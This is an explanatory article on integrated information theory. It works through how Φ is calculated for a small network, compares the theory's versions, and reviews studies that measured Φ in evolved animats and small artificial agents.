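# Measures of integrated information computed on trained artificial neural networks

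## What integrated information is and how it is calculated for a small network

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. He and a group centred on the University of Wisconsin–Madison have since revised it several times. The theory identifies consciousness with a kind of causal power. It holds that a physical system is conscious if its parts affect one another in such a way that the system cannot be split into independent pieces without losing some of that power. In the theory, the amount of consciousness is a quantity written Φ and pronounced "phi". Calculating Φ requires only a list of units and a table of how they change state, so in principle it can be done for an artificial neural network as well as for a piece of brain. Researchers have been computing Φ or similar quantities for artificial neural networks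 since 2011.

IIT starts from experience and works towards the physical world. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the current version of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) begin with features that they think no experience could lack. An experience exists, and exists for whoever has it; it is specific, it is one whole, it has definite borders, and it has inner structure. They turn each feature into a requirement on the physical system behind the experience. For instance, the unity of experience becomes the requirement that the system's causal power be irreducible. To exist physically here means only that an observer can change the thing and see it change other things. Finally, they hold that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects that such a system has in its present state, and Φ measures how much of that structure there is.

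Many researchers reject this, and the evidence does not settle it, but the calculation is the same whoever is right. IIT inspired a measure of how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is, and this measure falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. In a fairly sympathetic review, *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) count that as an achievement but add that weaker versions of IIT, and arguably rival theories, fit the result equally well. They also think one can accept IIT without placing all states of consciousness on a single scale.

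### Units, a state and a table

The calculation starts with a choice of grain, meaning what counts as a unit, which states a unit can be in, and how long one time step lasts. According to the theory, the correct grain is the one that gives the highest integrated information. In practice, almost everybody fixes a grain in advance and calculates integrated information only for that grain.

A simple example network has two units, A and B, each either ON or OFF. At each time step, B copies A's previous state correctly with probability 0.9, and A copies B's previous state correctly with probability 0.8. Neither unit directly affects itself, and both are currently ON. The network's transition probability matrix has one row for each possible state of the pair.

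| State now (A, B) | Chance that A is ON next | Chance that B is ON next | Chance that both are ON next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON, ON | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| ON, OFF | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| OFF, ON | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| OFF, OFF | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. This is valid only because IIT assumes that units influence each other from one step to the next and never within a step, which makes their next states independent given the present state. If A and B shared a source of noise, this assumption would fail and the last column would be wrong.

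When a system is part of a larger network, the calculation treats the units outside it as background and averages out their influence. The pair here has no units outside it, so this step does not apply.

### The cause and effect that a state picks out

The next question is how much the present state constrains what comes after it and what came before. IIT 4.0 measures this with intrinsic information. Write $s$ for the present state and $\bar{s}$ for some candidate next state. On the effect side, the formula in the published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* is

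$$ii_e(s,\bar{s}) = p_e(\bar{s}\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(\bar{s}\mid s)}{p_e(\bar{s})}$$

Here $p_e(\bar{s}\mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ leads to $\bar{s}$, and $p_e(\bar{s})$ is the same probability averaged over all present states with equal weight. The logarithm ("informativeness") is large when $s$ makes $\bar{s}$ much more likely than it is on average. The factor in front ("selectivity") is large when the probability is concentrated on $\bar{s}$. Because of this factor, the unit is not quite a bit and is called an ibit.

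A and B are both ON now, and their most likely next state is also both ON, with probability 0.72. Averaged over the four rows, the probability of that next state is (0.72 + 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.25. The intrinsic effect information is therefore 0.72 × log₂(0.72 / 0.25), or about 1.10 ibits. Every other next state is less probable than its average over the four rows, so its intrinsic effect information is negative, and "both ON" is the effect state.

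The cause side runs backwards. If $\bar{s}$ is now a candidate earlier state, then

$$ii_c(s,\bar{s}) = p_c^{\leftarrow}(\bar{s}\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_c(s\mid \bar{s})}{p_c(s)}$$

where $p_c^{\leftarrow}$ is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that $\bar{s}$ came before $s$, on the assumption that all earlier states were equally likely to begin with. In this example the last column of the table happens to sum to 1, so it already contains those backward probabilities. "Both ON" is the best candidate for the cause as well, again with 1.10 ibits.

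Because of selectivity, noise lowers the measure sharply. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) describe a system of four noiseless units with 4 ibits of intrinsic information on each side. When just one unit goes to its expected state only 60 per cent of the time, the figure for the whole system drops to 1.95 ibits.

### Cutting the system

Intrinsic information belongs to the pair as a whole, but two unconnected devices on a shelf could have plenty of it between them. What matters for IIT is how much disappears when somebody cuts the system into parts. To cut the connection from A to B means to replace what B receives from A with a coin flip, and then to recompute the probability of the effect state that the intact system had already picked out. Write $p$ for the probability of that effect state in the intact system and $p_\theta$ for its probability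 after a cut $\theta$. The loss on the effect side is then

$$\varphi_e(s,\theta) = \max\left(0,\ p\,\log_2\frac{p}{p_\theta}\right)$$

A cut that makes the effect state more likely therefore counts as zero loss. The cause has a matching $\varphi_c$, and the loss under a given cut is the smaller of the cause and effect values. In this example they are equal.

| Connection cut | Chance of "both ON" after the cut | Loss in ibits | Connections severed | Loss per connection |
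|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| B to A | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1.10 | 2 | 0.55 |

System integrated information, φ_s, is the loss under the cut that matters least. To find that cut one compares losses after dividing each by the largest loss that any system of the same size could suffer there:

$$\varphi_s(s) = \varphi_s(s,\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \frac{\varphi_s(s,\theta)}{\sum_i |S^{(i)}|\,|X^{(i)}|}$$

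The denominator is the sum, over all parts, of the number of units in the part times the number of units whose signals to it the cut removes. This sum counts the connections that could run across the cut, whether or not they exist, and Marshall and colleagues proved that it equals the maximum possible loss. The divided loss is used only to choose the cut, and φ_s is the undivided loss for that cut. For A and B, the chosen cut removes the connection from B to A, and φ_s is 0.49 ibits.

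With only two units the division changes nothing, since 0.49 is the smallest figure in either column. It matters in larger systems, where splitting off a single unit cuts few connections and would often give the smallest figure for that reason alone. Dividing by the number of connections cut lets the calculation find where the system is weakly connected. Marshall and colleagues compared three networks of four noisy units. φ_s was 48 per cent of the intrinsic information in a symmetrically wired network, 21 per cent in a network of two strongly connected pairs with weak links between them, and 10 per cent in a network where one unit was weakly connected to a strongly connected group of three.

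These steps can be checked against an example in the IIT 4.0 paper, a ring of six units in which each copies its predecessor with a reliability of about 0.982. The chance that all six copy correctly is 0.897, and cutting one link loses 0.897 × log₂(0.982 / 0.5), or 0.87 ibits. If the ring is split into two arcs of three units, a one-way cut severs one actual link out of nine possible ones and a two-way cut severs two out of eighteen, so the two tie when the loss is divided by the number of possible links. The paper's rule for ties is to take the cut with the larger loss before this division. That gives 1.747 ibits, and the published value is 1.74.

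The tie rule can make φ_s change abruptly when the network barely changes. Two noiseless units that copy each other lose 1 ibit under either one-way cut and 2 ibits under both together. This is another tie, so φ_s is 2. If one of the links becomes very slightly unreliable, the tie disappears and φ_s drops to about 1.

### From φ_s to Φ

So far the calculation has treated A and B together as the system. In general, one has to calculate φ_s for every subset of a network, because under IIT only one of several overlapping candidates can be conscious. This is the candidate with the highest φ_s, called a complex. In IIT's three-unit illustration, the pair of the first two units has a φ_s of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and the first unit alone has 0.04. The pair is therefore the complex, and the three-unit system does not count as an entity, even though it is fairly well integrated. In the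 worked example, neither A nor B acts on itself, so each has a φ_s of zero alone and the pair is the complex.

IIT 4.0 calculates Φ only for a complex, and it does not cut the whole again at this stage. Each subset of units inside the complex contributes a *distinction* if it has a cause and an effect of its own that do not reduce to those of smaller subsets. The distinction's value is the smaller of its cause and effect figures. Unit A being ON makes it more likely that B was ON one step earlier (0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.54) and that B will be ON at the next step (0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.76), so A's distinction has a value of 0.54. The figures for unit B are reversed, 0.76 for the cause and 0.54 for the effect, so its distinction also has a value of 0.54. The subset {A, B} adds no distinction, because its power over the pair is only A's power over B together with B's power over A.

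*Relations* are overlaps among these causes and effects, and they exist where two or more of them concern the same unit in the same state. A distinction can overlap with itself, as both do here, because A's cause and effect are both "B is ON" and B's are both "A is ON". Each self-relation has the full value of its distinction, 0.54. The two distinctions have no relation to each other, because one concerns only B and the other only A. Adding the values of the two distinctions and two self-relations gives a Φ of about 2.17 ibits.

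The six-unit ring also passes this test. In the state the paper uses, with one unit ON and five OFF, the ring has six distinctions, each with a value of 0.956. Four pairs of distinctions overlap in a consistent state, and each of these relations has a value of 0.478 because half of each distinction's units take part. The total is 7.65, which matches the paper's figure.

φ_s therefore determines which units form a single complex, and Φ measures how much structure that complex has. Another six-unit network, called a specialised lattice, has many cross-connections and a different input–output rule for each unit. Like the ring, it is a single complex, but it has 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations. Its Φ is 11,452 ibits, about 1,500 times that of the ring.

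All these values are for one state of the system. The pair of copying units has the same φ_s and Φ in each of its four states, which is unusual. To get a single number for a network, researchers have to average over its states somehow. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, a sleep study that uses the IIT 4.0 formulas, calculates Φ for every state and weights each value by how often that state occurred.

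### A connection in one direction only

Deleting the connection from B to A leaves A with no input, so A comes ON at random half the time, while B still copies A with reliability 0.9. The pair still has 0.38 ibits of intrinsic information, because "both ON" now leads to "both ON" with probability 0.45, against a chance level of 0.25. But the cut that replaces A's input from B with noise changes no probabilities, because A no longer has that input. The loss from this cut is zero, which is the minimum, so φ_s is zero.

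The same argument applies to networks of any size. If signals cannot get from every unit to every other unit and back, some one-way cut severs no connections, so φ_s is exactly zero, however strong the network's connections are. This is true of any feedforward network, because its signals run from input to output and never return. The result depends on counting one-way cuts. Marshall and colleagues count them because, they argue, a part that cannot affect the rest of a system, or be affected by it, does not belong to that system. Readers who find that reason weak should probably also doubt the zeros that IIT assigns because of it.

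### Why watching is not enough

Each row of a transition probability matrix gives the probabilities of what happens next if someone *puts* the system into a given state. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in their paper on PyPhi, the open-source program that most people use for these calculations. One sets the system to each of its possible states, records the state one step later, and repeats the trial many times if the units are noisy.

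Recording a system as it runs may not reveal its full transition matrix. Take the noiseless pair again, in which A copies B and B copies A. If both units start OFF, they stay OFF, so a recording of any length shows only one of the matrix's four rows. Two units stuck at OFF would produce the same recording, and so would two units that each copy their own state and ignore the other. The recording therefore can't distinguish the copying pair, which has a φ_s of 2, from these two alternatives, which both have a φ_s of 0. Starting with one unit ON and one OFF helps only a little, because the pair then alternates between two states and never visits the other two.

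Noise makes recordings more informative because a noisy system visits more of its states. The pair with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would eventually visit all four. Even then, an outside influence that drives both units can produce a correlation that looks like a connection between them. Mayner and colleagues warn that a matrix built from an observed time series, such as an electrical recording of the brain, may violate the calculation's assumptions.

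The calculation of what chance would produce in IIT also gives every state equal weight, even states the system rarely enters. A recording weights states by how often they occur, so even a complete recording measures something different unless the analyst corrects for this. Intervention is easy in principle for artificial networks, because a programmer can set any artificial neuron to any value, which no one can do to a living brain.

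### Three quantities with one name

The definition of Φ has changed as the theory has been revised, but the symbol has stayed the same. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced IIT 3.0, the version used to calculate many of the published figures for artificial networks. The last column of the table gives results calculated by hand for the same A and B, both ON, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8.

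| Version | What Φ is | How it measures difference | Φ of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT 2.0 (2008) | What the whole system's state reveals about its previous state, beyond what the parts reveal separately, at the weakest cut; effects play no role | Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory | 0.81 bits |
| IIT 3.0 (2014) | The distance between the system's full set of irreducible causes and effects and the set that remains after the weakest one-way cut | Earth mover's distance, the cost of reshaping one distribution into another | 0.42 |
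| IIT 4.0 (2022–23) | The sum over all distinctions and relations in a complex; the loss at the weakest cut has its own symbol, φ_s | Intrinsic difference, the probability-weighted logarithm used above | 2.17 ibits (φ_s = 0.49) |

The units are the same in every row. A Φ of 0.8 from a 2011 paper and a Φ of 2.2 from a 2024 paper may therefore describe identical networks, and the older Φ is in some respects most similar to the newer φ_s. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) addressed this problem by calculating four quantities for the same simulated agents: one modelled loosely on IIT 2.0, Φ as defined in IIT 3.0, and both Φ and φ_s as defined in IIT 4.0.

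Even "4.0" covers more than one formula. The published paper treats background units differently from the preprint when looking for causes, and the printed φ_s of the single unit in its three-unit illustration is 0.04 instead of 0.06. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) made a larger change in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*. They argue that a system has power over itself only if it also has alternatives. They measure the alternatives by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the selected cause or effect state, and cap φ_s at that value. For A and B, −log₂ 0.72 is 0.47, so φ_s drops only from 0.49 to 0.47. For the noiseless pair, *p* is 1, so the cap is 0 and φ_s drops from 2 to 0. Under the revised formula, any fully deterministic network scores zero at the grain at which it is deterministic, whatever its wiring. Since ordinary software networks mostly update by fixed rules, the change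 could reduce many positive values in the literature to zero.

### What the calculation costs

The calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic for two units, but the work grows quickly as units are added. The numbers of states, subsets, cuts, and possible causes and effects each grow exponentially, and the searches over them are nested. In the 2018 paper on PyPhi, which implements IIT 3.0, Mayner and colleagues give a bound on the running time for *n* units that is proportional to *n* × 53ⁿ, so each extra unit multiplies the bound by a little more than 53.

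They timed the program on 32 processor cores, using rings of noisy majority gates, which are units that tend to follow the majority of their inputs. A ring of three units took about 1 second, five about 16 seconds, and seven about two and three-quarter hours. A shortcut that tries only the cuts separating one unit from the rest reduced the seven-unit time to 38 minutes, but it gives an upper bound rather than the exact value. They put the practical limit at 10 to 12 units.

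IIT 4.0 adds relations, which can number up to 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 in a network of n units, but a formula in the appendix gives the sum of their values without listing them. The matrix is a bigger obstacle because it has a row for every state. A network of 300 two-state units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no one can set it to each state in turn. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units. Figures reported for large networks therefore come from a different formula, a tiny selection of the units, or both.

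### The program and the machine

The table defines units A and B by stipulation, with no actual physical system behind them. IIT 4.0 uses its own small networks similarly, to illustrate how the method would apply to a hypothetical physical system. The case of a trained neural network is less clear because the network runs on physical hardware, but it is not obvious that this hardware is the system the table describes.

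A researcher who takes the artificial neurons of such a network as units, and derives the probabilities from its weights or activations, obtains a software-level estimate, which is a value for the network as defined in the program. The computer that runs the program can also be described in terms of transistors, voltages and clock cycles, and this description has its own matrix and its own complexes. The computer's physical wiring need not match the network's connections. A connection from A to B in the program may be implemented as a number written to memory and read back later, and the same circuits may update A at one moment and B at the next. Moving the program to a different computer leaves the software-level estimate unchanged but may change the physical value.

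In IIT, the hardware and software descriptions are not interchangeable. Albantakis and colleagues note that the formulas also work for simulated systems, but that the results capture physical existence only if somebody can physically observe and manipulate the units. They also require each unit to be irreducible in itself, which they think is likely for real neurons and false for simulated ones. This is part of why they expect ordinary computers to have little or no consciousness. Someone who believes that consciousness depends on the organisation of a computation, whatever the hardware, would have a reason to use the software description instead. That reason is not part of IIT, and they would still have to explain why Φ, which was derived as a measure of physical causal power, is the right thing to calculate there.

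## The first measurements: evolved agents whose Φ rose with fitness, 2011 to 2015

Researchers first calculated Φ for small example networks. In 2011 they applied it to networks that had evolved to perform a task. These networks controlled animats, simulated agents with a few sensors and motors. They evolved by random mutation and selection, whereas almost all of today's neural networks are trained by gradient descent. At first the researchers mainly wanted a measure of complexity that rises as an agent gets better at its task. A positive result for Φ would also matter to IIT, because if integration helps an agent succeed, selection would have favored integrated brains.

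### How an animat's network evolves

*Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) used an animat with 12 two-state units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units that could serve as memory. Logic gates compute the units' values. Each gate reads up to four units, looks up their combined state in a table of probabilities, and writes the result to up to three units at the next time step. Gates can write to motors and internal units but not to sensors. The program clears every unit before each update, so an animat can remember something only if a gate keeps rewriting it.

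The genome is a circular list of whole numbers from 0 to 255. A gene begins wherever 213 follows 42. The numbers that follow specify how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which units it reads and writes, and its probability table. A gate with three inputs and two outputs needs 32 table entries. Mutations change, copy, insert or delete single numbers, and occasionally duplicate or delete a whole gene, at an average rate of one change per genome per generation. A mutation can rewire the network or alter a gate's behaviour, but many have no effect because most of an evolved genome lies outside any working gene.

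Each population starts with 300 random genomes. The program builds a network from each genome, runs the animat through the task and scores it. Individual animats don't learn during their lives. The three best genomes normally pass unchanged into the next generation. Mutated copies fill the remaining places, with higher-scoring genomes leaving more copies, up to ten each. Since every genome has only one parent, researchers can trace a single line of ancestors back from the final population and measure Φ along it.

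The task was a maze of parallel walls, each with one door at a random position. In a doorway, the animat received one bit indicating whether the next door was to its right. The bit disappeared as soon as the animat left the doorway, so only an animat with memory could use it. At each of 300 time steps, the animat scored points for being close to the last door, plus a point for every time it had already completed the maze. The team changed the maze every 100 generations to stop animats adapting to one layout. They ran the experiment 64 times, for 50,000 generations each.

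In the most successful run, the animat at generation 2,000 could go through a door in front of it but otherwise wandered at random, and it reached 16 per cent of the best possible score. By generation 14,000 the score had risen to 48 per cent. Around generation 15,000 the animat began to store the doorway bit in an internal unit, and by generation 49,000 the score had reached 88 per cent. A controller the researchers wrote by hand scored 93 per cent.

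### Φ and atomic Φ

IIT 2.0 was the current version of the theory, and Edlund and colleagues adapted its Φ so that they could calculate it from recordings of animats moving through mazes. For a division *P* of the network *X* into *k* parts, they calculated

$$EI(P)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} H\big(P^{(i)}_t \mid P^{(i)}_{t+1}\big)-H\big(X_t\mid X_{t+1}\big)$$

Here *H* is conditional entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about an earlier state once the later state is known. The sum is the uncertainty left when each part is considered separately, and the last term is the uncertainty left when the network is considered as a whole. Φ is the value of *EI* at the weakest division, which is the division where *EI* divided by (*k* − 1) times the number of units in the smallest part is lowest.

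For the copying pair A and B from the worked example, the formula's sum is 2 bits, because neither unit's state gives any information about its own previous state. The state of the pair leaves 1.19 bits of uncertainty about the pair's previous state. Φ is the difference, 0.81 bits, which matches the IIT 2.0 value given earlier.

A single disconnected unit makes Φ zero for the whole network. Edlund and colleagues therefore searched for the subset of units with the highest Φ, which they called the main complex. This is slow, because 12 units alone can be divided into parts in more than four million ways, and each subset has its own divisions. The *atomic Φ* avoids the search by using one fixed cut, in which every unit is a separate part:

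$$\Phi_{\text{atom}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(X^{(i)}_t\mid X^{(i)}_{t+1}\big)-H\big(X_t\mid X_{t+1}\big)$$

It is also the sum of two simpler quantities. One is the information the whole network carries from one step to the next beyond what the units carry individually. The other, called multi-information, is the amount of correlation among the units at a single moment.

The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with fitness across the 64 runs at generation 49,000. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that ranking the runs by the measure or by fitness gives the same order.

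| Measure | Correlation with fitness |
|---|---|
| Φ of the main complex | 0.94 |
| Atomic Φ | 0.78 |
| Multi-information | 0.78 |
| Predictive information (from sensors to motors one step later) | 0.63 |
| Information carried over time beyond the individual units | 0.55 |
| Total information carried from one step to the next | 0.34 |

In a 2011 review, *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology*, team member Christoph Adami called the Φ of the main complex the "clear winner". The team attributed this to memory, because predictive information covers only the route from sensors to motors and should become less useful once an animat also acts on something it has stored. Consistent with this, the runs fell into two groups, one above 70 per cent fitness and one below about 60, and every animat in the upper group used the doorway bit.

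But Edlund and colleagues also report findings that don't fit this explanation well. The main complex usually consisted only of sensors and motors, and occasionally included the memory unit. In some runs predictive information did well even though the animat used memory, and the researchers could not explain why.

### A minimum that rises with fitness

Two years later, a partly overlapping team repeated the experiment with 126 new runs of 60,000 generations (Joshi, Tononi and Koch 2013, *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*). The correlation between fitness and the Φ of the main complex was weaker, at 0.79 instead of 0.94. The team also calculated a correlation within each run, using the ancestors at every thousandth generation. These correlations averaged 0.69 with a variance of 0.24, a very wide spread for a number that cannot exceed 1.

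The plots of Φ against fitness show the reason for the spread. At each level of fitness there is a minimum Φ that every animat has, and this minimum increases with fitness. Above it, Φ varies widely, limited only by the theoretical maximum of 12 bits. Many animats are just above the minimum, so the empty region below it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a given level of fitness requires a certain amount of Φ, but that an animat can have much more without doing any better. The simulation doesn't penalize extra complexity, whereas a real brain needs energy to support it. The researchers explain the high correlation found in 2011 in the same way. The correlation is high when most animats happen to be near the minimum, and weakens as more of them move further above it.

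They also designed a near-optimal animat by hand and named it Einstein. Its main complex has a Φ of 1.68 bits, only slightly above the minimum for its fitness. So an animat can run the maze well without the extra Φ that evolution often produced.

The same rising minimum appeared in the three other measures they tried: the information passing from sensors to motors, the information passing from the network's whole state to its next state, and atomic Φ. Atomic Φ was higher than the Φ of the main complex in every network. With these formulas it has to be an upper bound, because cutting a part into smaller pieces can only increase the uncertainty about its past, although Edlund and colleagues had written that it was neither an upper nor a lower bound.

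In a control experiment, Joshi and colleagues let 64 populations evolve normally for 45,000 generations and then chose parents at random. Before the change, the best fitness was 91 per cent and the highest Φ was 1.57 bits. A thousand generations later, the fittest animat had a fitness of 0.03 per cent and a Φ of 0.12 bits. Selection had evidently been maintaining both, but this does not show that it maintained fitness through Φ, because mutation without selection presumably damages every functional part of a network.

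### Rewarding Φ directly

A more direct test is to select for Φ and see whether performance improves. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015) did this with atomic Φ in *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems*, though they were trying to improve the search method rather than test IIT. Evolution can get stuck when every small change to a fairly good animat makes it worse, even if a much better design exists. Rewarding a second property might help the population get past that point.

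They tried eight such properties, some from information theory and some simple features of the genome or the wiring. In each case they multiplied the animat's task score by the property and selected on the product, with 128 repeats. In one of the two tasks, the animat had to catch or avoid falling blocks, and the other required memory and logic. Atomic Φ helped in both. They show the gains only as plotted curves, so there is no single figure for how much faster evolution became. Their results and conclusions are also inconsistent about the effect of rewarding sparse or dense wiring.

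In the block-catching task, the most helpful property was genome size, which has nothing to do with integration. A longer genome probably helps because it gives mutation more material to work on. Atomic Φ may also help indirectly, for example by favouring networks with more active connections. So the experiment shows that rewarding atomic Φ can help the search, but not whether the successful animats needed the integration. Kirkpatrick (2021), a doctoral student in the same group, later rewarded the information that internal units hold about the environment beyond what the sensors currently show, and reported both benefits and limitations. The idea has since reappeared as a Φ-based reward for language models.

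### Does integration do the work?

Every animat had 12 units, so the number of units cannot explain the 2011 and 2013 correlations. But the animats could differ in their numbers of gates and connections, and neither team compared animats with equal numbers of them. A network with few working connections will tend to have both a low score and a low Φ. Separating the effect of integration from that of connectivity would require animats that are equally well connected but differ in how integrated they are.

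I think a more serious problem is that both teams calculated Φ from recordings.

Suppose two sensors detect the same obstacle, which is present or absent at random at each step. Each sensor's previous state is uncertain by 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, but the pair's joint previous state is uncertain by only 1 bit because the sensors always agree. The formula therefore gives the pair a Φ of 1 bit, although neither sensor affects the other. This Φ consists entirely of multi-information, which predicted fitness almost exactly as well as atomic Φ did in the 2011 data.

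For comparison, the Φ of the main complex was nearly always below 2 bits in those animats, and the main complex was mostly sensors and motors. Some of this Φ may therefore come from sensors that respond to the same wall, or from movements that change what the sensors detect next. The minimum may rise for a similar reason. An animat stuck against a wall produces an almost constant recording, so all four measures are close to zero. An animat that gets through the maze quickly must have varied sensor and motor states, which raises the lowest value these measures can take.

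IIT 3.0 and 4.0, which replaced this formula, use interventions and one-way cuts. Since no gate can write to a sensor, any set of units that includes a sensor scores zero under them, and most of the main complexes of 2011 would not qualify as complexes today. Two of the evolved animats' circuits suggest that the ranking could also change. Edlund and colleagues describe the main circuit of their best animat, with 88 per cent fitness, as feedforward, apart from units that maintain their own state. Another animat, with 74 per cent, relied on a feedback loop between its motors and its memory unit, a kind of wiring to which the later formulas give higher values.

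The choice of formula also mattered when Langer and colleagues compared several measures on the same agents, which learned to avoid walls. They related each measure to free energy, which here means how poorly an agent predicts its next observation. In agents with four internal units, the measure modelled on IIT 2.0 and multi-information both rose strongly as free energy fell, while the IIT 4.0 quantities were much more weakly related to it. How well an agent predicted its observations had almost no correlation with how well it avoided walls.

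Even atomic Φ does not always rise. In *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information*, Sheneman, Schossau and Hintze (2019) evolved animats that could also learn during their lives. The average atomic Φ of the successful lineages fell over 200,000 generations. They explain that random networks can start with a high value and that only good performers need a minimum amount. They again found a rising minimum, although they drew the line by hand. Learning within a lifetime also lowered Φ, although they state in the abstract that it increases integration.

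The best case that integration is useful comes from animats analysed with IIT 3.0. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) found that some animats solved a simple task perfectly with a Φ of zero, while tasks that required more memory favoured integrated networks. They argue that feedback lets a few units perform more functions, which helps when units are scarce. They accept that a network without integration could in principle solve any task given enough units and time. On this view, the minimum Φ that Joshi and colleagues found depends on the limits placed on the animats, and a larger network could do the same task with less Φ, or none.

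## Small agents analysed with IIT 3.0 and 4.0, 2014 to 2026

In the maze experiments, researchers calculated Φ from recordings. In 2014, Albantakis and colleagues used interventions instead, and applied the IIT 3.0 formulas to each evolved network's full transition probability matrix. Their animats were also smaller, with eight units instead of twelve.

### Catching and avoiding blocks

The task resembles the video game Tetris. A block falls through a world 16 squares wide and 36 high. At each time step it moves one square down and one square sideways, and it wraps around at the sides. The animat is three squares wide and sits on the bottom row. It must be under blocks of one size when they land and clear of blocks of another size. Two sensors point straight up from the animat's outer squares, with a blind spot between them. Two motors move it left or right, and four internal units can serve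 as memory. All eight units are either ON or OFF and follow deterministic rules.

The sensors register only what is overhead at the moment, so the animat must compare two time steps to find out which way a block is moving. Width is harder to determine. If the animat stands still, a block of width *k* keeps a sensor ON for *k* steps, and the animat has to keep track of them. Only blocks at least three squares wide can cover both sensors at once. In Task 1, this is enough to tell the two kinds of block apart from a single reading of the sensors. It does not help in Task 2, where no block is that wide, or in Task 4, where every block is. Telling the blocks apart in Task 4 takes a memory of at least three time steps.

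For each task the team evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 60,000 generations, starting from networks with no connections. Fitness was the percentage of 128 blocks that an animat handled correctly. Every 512 generations along the line of descent, they calculated Φ for each state the animat had passed through and averaged the values, weighting each by how often its state occurred. They also counted *concepts*, the IIT 3.0 name for what IIT 4.0 calls distinctions. Four internal units can have at most 15 concepts, one for each non-empty subset.

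The correlations in the table are Spearman correlations with fitness along each line of descent, averaged over the 50 lines.

| Task | Catch widths | Avoid widths | Average final fitness | Correlation of concepts with fitness | Correlation of Φ with fitness | Best fitness with Φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 0.38 | 0.11 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.55 | 0.21 | 100% |
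| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0.47 | 0.27 | 96.1% |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 89.8% |

The number of concepts and Φ both increased over the generations, and both ended higher in the tasks that needed more memory. The team plotted the averages without listing them, but in their tests on the last 3,000 generations, Φ was higher in Tasks 2, 3 and 4 than in Task 1 (p = 0.019, 0.011 and 0.004), even though the animats performed worse in Tasks 3 and 4. The number of concepts followed the same pattern.

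To compare tasks at equal fitness, they also took the seven fittest lines from Task 4, whose average fitness matched that of Task 1. The Φ of these seven was higher than in any other task. However, Φ and fitness are correlated within Task 4, so choosing the fittest lines also tends to select those with high Φ, which weakens the comparison.

A better test kept the blocks the same and disabled one of the animat's sensors. The shortcut in Task 1 then no longer works, so the task requires memory. Average fitness fell to 82.8 per cent, while Φ and the number of concepts both rose well above their two-sensor values. Disabling one motor also raised Φ. Adding a little noise to the sensors had no effect on average, although the 20 lines that performed best with the noise had more concepts. These results are fairly good evidence that the need for memory raises Φ in networks this small.

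The correlations with fitness are modest, ranging from 0.11 to 0.50, compared with an average of 0.69 within each run of the 2013 maze study. Both the task and the formula changed, so the difference can't be attributed to either alone. Other measures behaved differently even on the same animats. The information that a network's state carries about its next state rose in every task, while the information passing from sensors to motors rose and then fell in Tasks 1 and 2 as the animats came to rely on memory.

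### Perfect scores with a Φ of zero

Thirteen of the 50 lines reached a perfect score in Task 1, and seven of those had a Φ of zero. In Task 2, six of the 22 lines with perfect scores had a Φ of zero. In one Task 1 line, the animats had evolved an integrated complex by generation 9,216 but lost it by generation 13,824, and their fitness jumped at that point. In another line, fitness stayed at 87.5 per cent for tens of thousands of generations without a complex. The animats formed one at generation 51,712 and had a perfect score about 500 generations later.

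The solvers with zero Φ did have some loops. Each had two internal units that fed back onto themselves but not onto each other, which gave it all the memory it needed. Under IIT 3.0 such a network has zero Φ because a single unit can't be cut in two and so can't be a complex. IIT 4.0 allows a single unit to be a complex if it acts on itself, as in the theory's three-unit illustration, so some of these animats might contain single-unit complexes under that version. Under the 2025 revision, which assigns zero to any deterministic network, none of the animats would have a complex at this grain, including the highly integrated ones.

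In Task 4, the best animat with a Φ of zero scored 89.8 per cent, the best overall scored 97.7, and all eight evolved lines above 90 per cent had an integrated complex. Albantakis and colleagues explain that when several units feed back onto one another, a group of them can have a cause and effect that its members do not have separately, so the same few units can perform more functions. The fittest Task 4 animat had only three internal units, A, B and C, with an average Φ of 1.13. In the state it was in while following a block to the right, it had five concepts: one for each unit, one for A and C together, and one for B and C together. When A and C were both ON, the next state of the three units always switched on the right motor, so the team interpreted the concept for A and C as "keep going right".

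The argument depends on units being scarce, and the team could not rule out that four internal units would be enough to solve Task 4 with a Φ of zero. *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015) makes the stronger claim that animats with high Φ did better because they packed more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections. The 2014 experiment limited the number of units but let evolution choose the wiring, so it doesn't establish the claim about connections.

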